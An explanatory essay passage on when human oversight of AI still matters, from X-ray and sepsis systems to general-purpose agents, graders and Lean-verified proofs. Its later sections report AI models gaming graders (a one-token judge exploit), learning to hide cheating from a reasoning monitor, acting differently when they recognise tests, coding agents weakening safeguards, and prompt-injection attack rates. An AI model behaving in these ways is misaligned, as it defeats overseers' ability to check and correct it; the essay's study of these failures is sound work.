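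Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. But if a hospital plans for doctors to take over from the AI in an emergency, they need to keep the skills to do its work. The hospital can schedule regular work without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand, and measure how well the doctors do.

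### Which purposes of oversight survive a superhuman average?

People oversee AI systems partly to correct individual decisions, but this reason for oversight is weaker when a system is more accurate than people on average. A less accurate person who overrules the system will usually make the results worse, unless they know a decisive fact or the case falls in one of the system's known weak spots. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, but it doesn't oblige them to do so whenever they disagree.

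Another purpose is to notice when the system has stopped working as it did in tests, because of a distribution shift, a faulty update or an attack. A good average on past cases doesn't reduce this need, and the person checking doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI. In the X-ray example, the doctor and the AI disagree on 6.8% of cases. If the AI's error rate jumped from 2% to 10%, they would disagree on 14%, and the expected number of disagreements in a weekly sample of 200 X-rays would rise from about 14 to 28, which would be easy to notice. An increase from 2% to 3% would add only about two, so staff would need larger samples or data on patients' outcomes to detect it.

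Doctors who see one patient at a time may not notice that a system performs badly, even when it performs very badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Someone has to collect results across many patients, including how often doctors override the system and whether the doctor or the system was right.

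A person's judgment can be valuable when a system is under attack, even if that person is much weaker than the system on ordinary cases. A novice who sees that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger should overrule it. Likewise, the 2% error rate in the X-ray example would be irrelevant if someone were altering the images.

People also still need the power to stop a system, because a fault can affect many decisions before anyone corrects it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 1,000 X-rays a day and suspects a fault that would make the AI wrong half the time. Switching to doctors for a day would prevent 450 errors if the fault is real and cause 30 extra ones if it isn't. On these figures, the hospital should switch if it thinks the chance of a fault is above about 6%. This assumes it has enough doctors to read 1,000 X-rays, which may no longer be true if it has cut staff because the AI works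 so well.

Human oversight can make someone answerable for a decision. An AI can't compensate a patient or lose a licence, however accurate it is. But making a person responsible doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One likely reason is that judges can point to the recommendation if a lenient decision goes wrong.

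*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that doctors may be liable if they follow a wrong AI recommendation and also if they reject a right one. It is unfair to blame a doctor for approving an AI's mistake when the hospital allowed ten seconds for the check and expected agreement. The people who chose the system, set its limits and can switch it off are mainly responsible for its overall performance, but the doctor should answer for ignoring a decisive fact about the patient that the system did not take into account.

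## What changes when the work goes to general-purpose AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that does a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending email. Users can give a general-purpose agent any job they can describe, while scan readers and driverless cars each do one job. This range of jobs makes the agent's average performance harder to define and its failures harder to find in advance.

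### An average over which tasks?

A hip-fracture system's average performance depends on which patients come to the hospital, and the hospital has little control over that. Users of a general-purpose agent choose its tasks, partly based on what they think it can do, so the mix of tasks shifts whenever they change their minds about its abilities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents, shows how much the agents' success depends on the task. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

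Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. These figures aren't limited to tasks of two to four hours, so they aren't directly comparable with the 46%. At these rates, a team that delegated nine monitoring tasks for every such coding task would see about 74% of its tasks succeed, while a team with the reverse mix would see about 30%.

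OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may also have affected the trend. Researchers who learn which tasks agents do well will delegate more of them, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Growing trust could lower the rate if it leads researchers to delegate harder work.

A benchmark's fixed list of tasks may not resemble anyone's real work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a given probability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to score them. Naam estimates that METR's measure would give the best models of September 2026 a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data. When Naam compares the same models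 on both measures, the gap is still 33-fold. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, since researchers sometimes ask an agent to make a bad idea work.

An agent can therefore be superhuman on one list of tasks and of little use on another. A company that wants to know how well an agent will do its work has to test the agent on a sample of that work, and test it again when staff start delegating a new kind of work.

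### Long chains and repeated runs

Long tasks have many steps, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the result. Small error rates add up, as they did in KataGo's endgames. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred independent steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. An improvement that is barely visible in a test of single steps can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

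Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back and correct it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps spoil the task, and the success rate over a hundred steps is again about 90%.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time. Two agents could each succeed in 90% of runs, even if agent A always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while agent B has a 90% chance on every task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the average success rate from the share of tasks on which every repeated run succeeds. With five runs per task, A would score 90% on the second measure and B about 59%.

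Which agent is more useful depends on what the user can check. An audit would find the tasks A can't do, and the user could give those to someone else. An audit wouldn't help with B, whose failures follow no pattern. But if the user can recognise a failed run, B can try again, and three tries give it a 99.9% chance of at least one success. A would fail the same tasks however often it tried.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, they score the task as

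(2p − 1)²

and average over all tasks. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. A would score 1 and B, over many runs, 0.64.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data. Accuracy improved greatly over those two years, but the overall reliability score improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. That score combines consistency, robustness to these changes and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when requests were reworded.

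The agents' confidence estimates matter for oversight because they are the easiest way to decide which outputs a person should check. Recent models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely than earlier models' did. But on the assistant tasks, their confidence was not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it was worse.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, and companies have released stronger models since. Inconsistency must also shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent with average success rate a has a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 when a is 60% but 0.96 when a is 99%. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of tasks of a few hours, far below the accuracy that would guarantee consistency. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks "may be a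 useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system."

### Agents that read what strangers write

An agent that handles email or browses the web reads text written by strangers. A language model receives this text in the same form as its user's instructions, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction from its user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants such text to make the agent do what the attacker wants, such as send them private files. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so a good reliability score is no evidence that an agent can resist them.

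Success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on the setting and on how often the attacker can try. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once about 79% of the time, or 57% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so attacks probably failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Anthropic's newer models may do better, but the success rate for a single attempt is still a poor guide to the danger from someone who can keep trying.

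A low rate in a developer's own tests may also reflect weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make a model break its rules. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Attacks designed for each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, much as retrained adversaries beat the defended Go programs.

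Attackers can subscribe to the same model the victim uses and practise on it without access to the victim's account. A message that works on one copy will probably work on many others, and sending it to thousands of people costs almost nothing. Many agents could then fail at once, as driverless cars with a shared flaw could, but an attacker would choose when it happened.

The surest protection is to limit what a successful attack can do. If an agent can read email but has no way to send anything out, it can't leak a file, whatever the email contains. This loses some convenience, since people often want such an agent to send replies. Alternatively, the agent can ask for approval before each message or payment, but people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

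### When one AI grades another

Agents produce far more work than people can read, so companies use other AI models to grade and monitor it. Such a grader may match human judgments of nearly all ordinary work and still be unreliable once a company trains an agent to score well with it. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including any behavior the grader mistakenly scores highly, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Training is in effect a search for the grader's weaknesses, similar to the Go adversary's million practice games against a frozen KataGo.

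Picking the highest-scoring answers has this effect even without training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the grader rate it above every good answer. The grader makes this mistake on 0.1% of randomly chosen answers, but a company that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of keeping a flawed one.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the problem in 2022. They used a large grader as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller graders to imitate it. As they optimised answers more strongly against a small grader, its scores kept rising, while the stand-in's scores rose, peaked and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the change in the stand-in's score followed

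d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the original model's, and α and β depend on the grader. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond d = α/β, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Larger graders made fewer exploitable mistakes, so the decline was slower.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues describe a more extreme failure. They were training a model to solve problems, using another language model to grade its answers. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only a short opening phrase, because the grader marked that phrase as correct.

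Monitors can fail in the same way. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's written reasoning and flag cheating on coding tasks. This worked well when they used the monitor only to observe. When they also penalised the agent for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. A company can avoid this by keeping at least one monitor out of training, though it then has to resist training away whatever that monitor finds.

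A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic looked for this in its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, using measurements of the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026) says in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% is uncertain because it relies on the judge model's conclusions. But if even half of those conclusions are right, good behaviour in these audits is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it seems.

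### Work that a proof checker can verify

None of this matters much if someone can reliably check the finished work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read it all, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

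Lean checks every step by fixed logical rules, so the result of the check does not depend on how reliable the system that wrote the proof is. If a system writes 100 attempted proofs and only one is correct, a reviewer who accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about two, one of which will probably be wrong. A checker that never accepts a false step would accept only the correct one.

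The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four separate checks. Experts examined the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code exactly matches that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

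A system that searches long enough for something a checker will accept might find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. Learned graders have the same problem. Using several checkers guards against it, because different teams wrote them in different programming languages and they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers have also been formally proven never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The community ran the checks on a plain export of the proof so that hidden code in the original files could not interfere.

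A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement is the one people intended. For the Riemann hypothesis there was little doubt about this, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported it the year before, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. For most other tasks, somebody has to write the statement first and can easily leave something out. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, and requires a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

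A valid proof may also fail to explain why the theorem is true. Two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the proof. A mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere will have to work them out, although the theorem is no less certain.

Mathematics without a completed formal check still needs human review. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A proof checker would not accept a step that depends on such an error. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on equations of fluid flow, was more cautious. In September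 he published three results that the proof checker Lean had verified and held back a fourth because the check had not finished, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

Formal checking is becoming practical for more work as AI gets better at writing formal proofs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a job mathematicians had expected to take years.

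Most delegated tasks have no check of this quality. Programmers can test code, but tests cover only some inputs, and an agent may pass them without solving the real problem. A treatment plan's results may take months to appear, and even then nobody knows how the patient would have done on a different plan. If an agent recommends funding one of two research projects over the other, the company will probably never find out what the rejected project would have produced.

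### Should AI do AI safety research?

The Rundown AI reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI help probably explained most of the acceleration. The main reason to delegate safety research early is that it will fall behind if companies automate the research that makes models more capable and leave safety research to people.

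AI is also well suited to some of the work. An agent that searches for prompt injections, or for weaknesses like KataGo's trouble with rings, can demonstrate each one it finds, and people can repeat the attack to confirm it without trusting the agent. But when the agent finds nothing, people have to trust that it searched well, because a careless or deliberately poor search may produce the same report as a thorough one. Many of the most important safety conclusions depend on a search finding nothing, such as the conclusion that a model has no hidden tendency to act against its users.

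The achievements that make AI seem ready for safety research come mostly from work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also covers tasks that depend on judgment. One task was designing new tests of AI systems, a common kind of safety research. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving even here, though. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

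Anthropic found similar weaknesses when teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise. The model's system card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For example, the model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A safety researcher with that habit could mistake a small change to a failed method for a solution.

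Training could make bad judgment harder to notice. If a company trains models to produce research that reviewers approve, the models will partly learn how to convince reviewers. Using other copies of the model as reviewers doesn't solve this, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

A model that has picked up goals its developers didn't intend would also have a conflict of interest, since it would be helping to design the methods for finding and correcting those goals. Nobody has shown that current models sabotage safety research for this reason. But according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent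 incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The argument from urgency also depends on how fast companies choose to develop AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would give people more time to do safety research and check what AI produces. But a single company can't rely on its competitors to slow down, so it may still have good reason to use AI for that research now.

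Urgency is a strong reason to let AI run experiments, search for weaknesses and propose methods, but a weak reason to accept its conclusions without an independent check. Suppose an AI designs a monitor for deceptive agents and reports that it catches 99% of cases. People can test the monitor on examples of deception that they planted themselves and that the AI couldn't access. This would expose an exaggerated figure, but only for the kinds of deception people already know how to plant. Using the monitor to justify supervising the same AI less is a high-stakes decision, because a mistake could go unnoticed until it had done serious harm. Before doing so, a company should ask outside researchers to try to defeat the monitor, and give them enough time and access to have a real chance.
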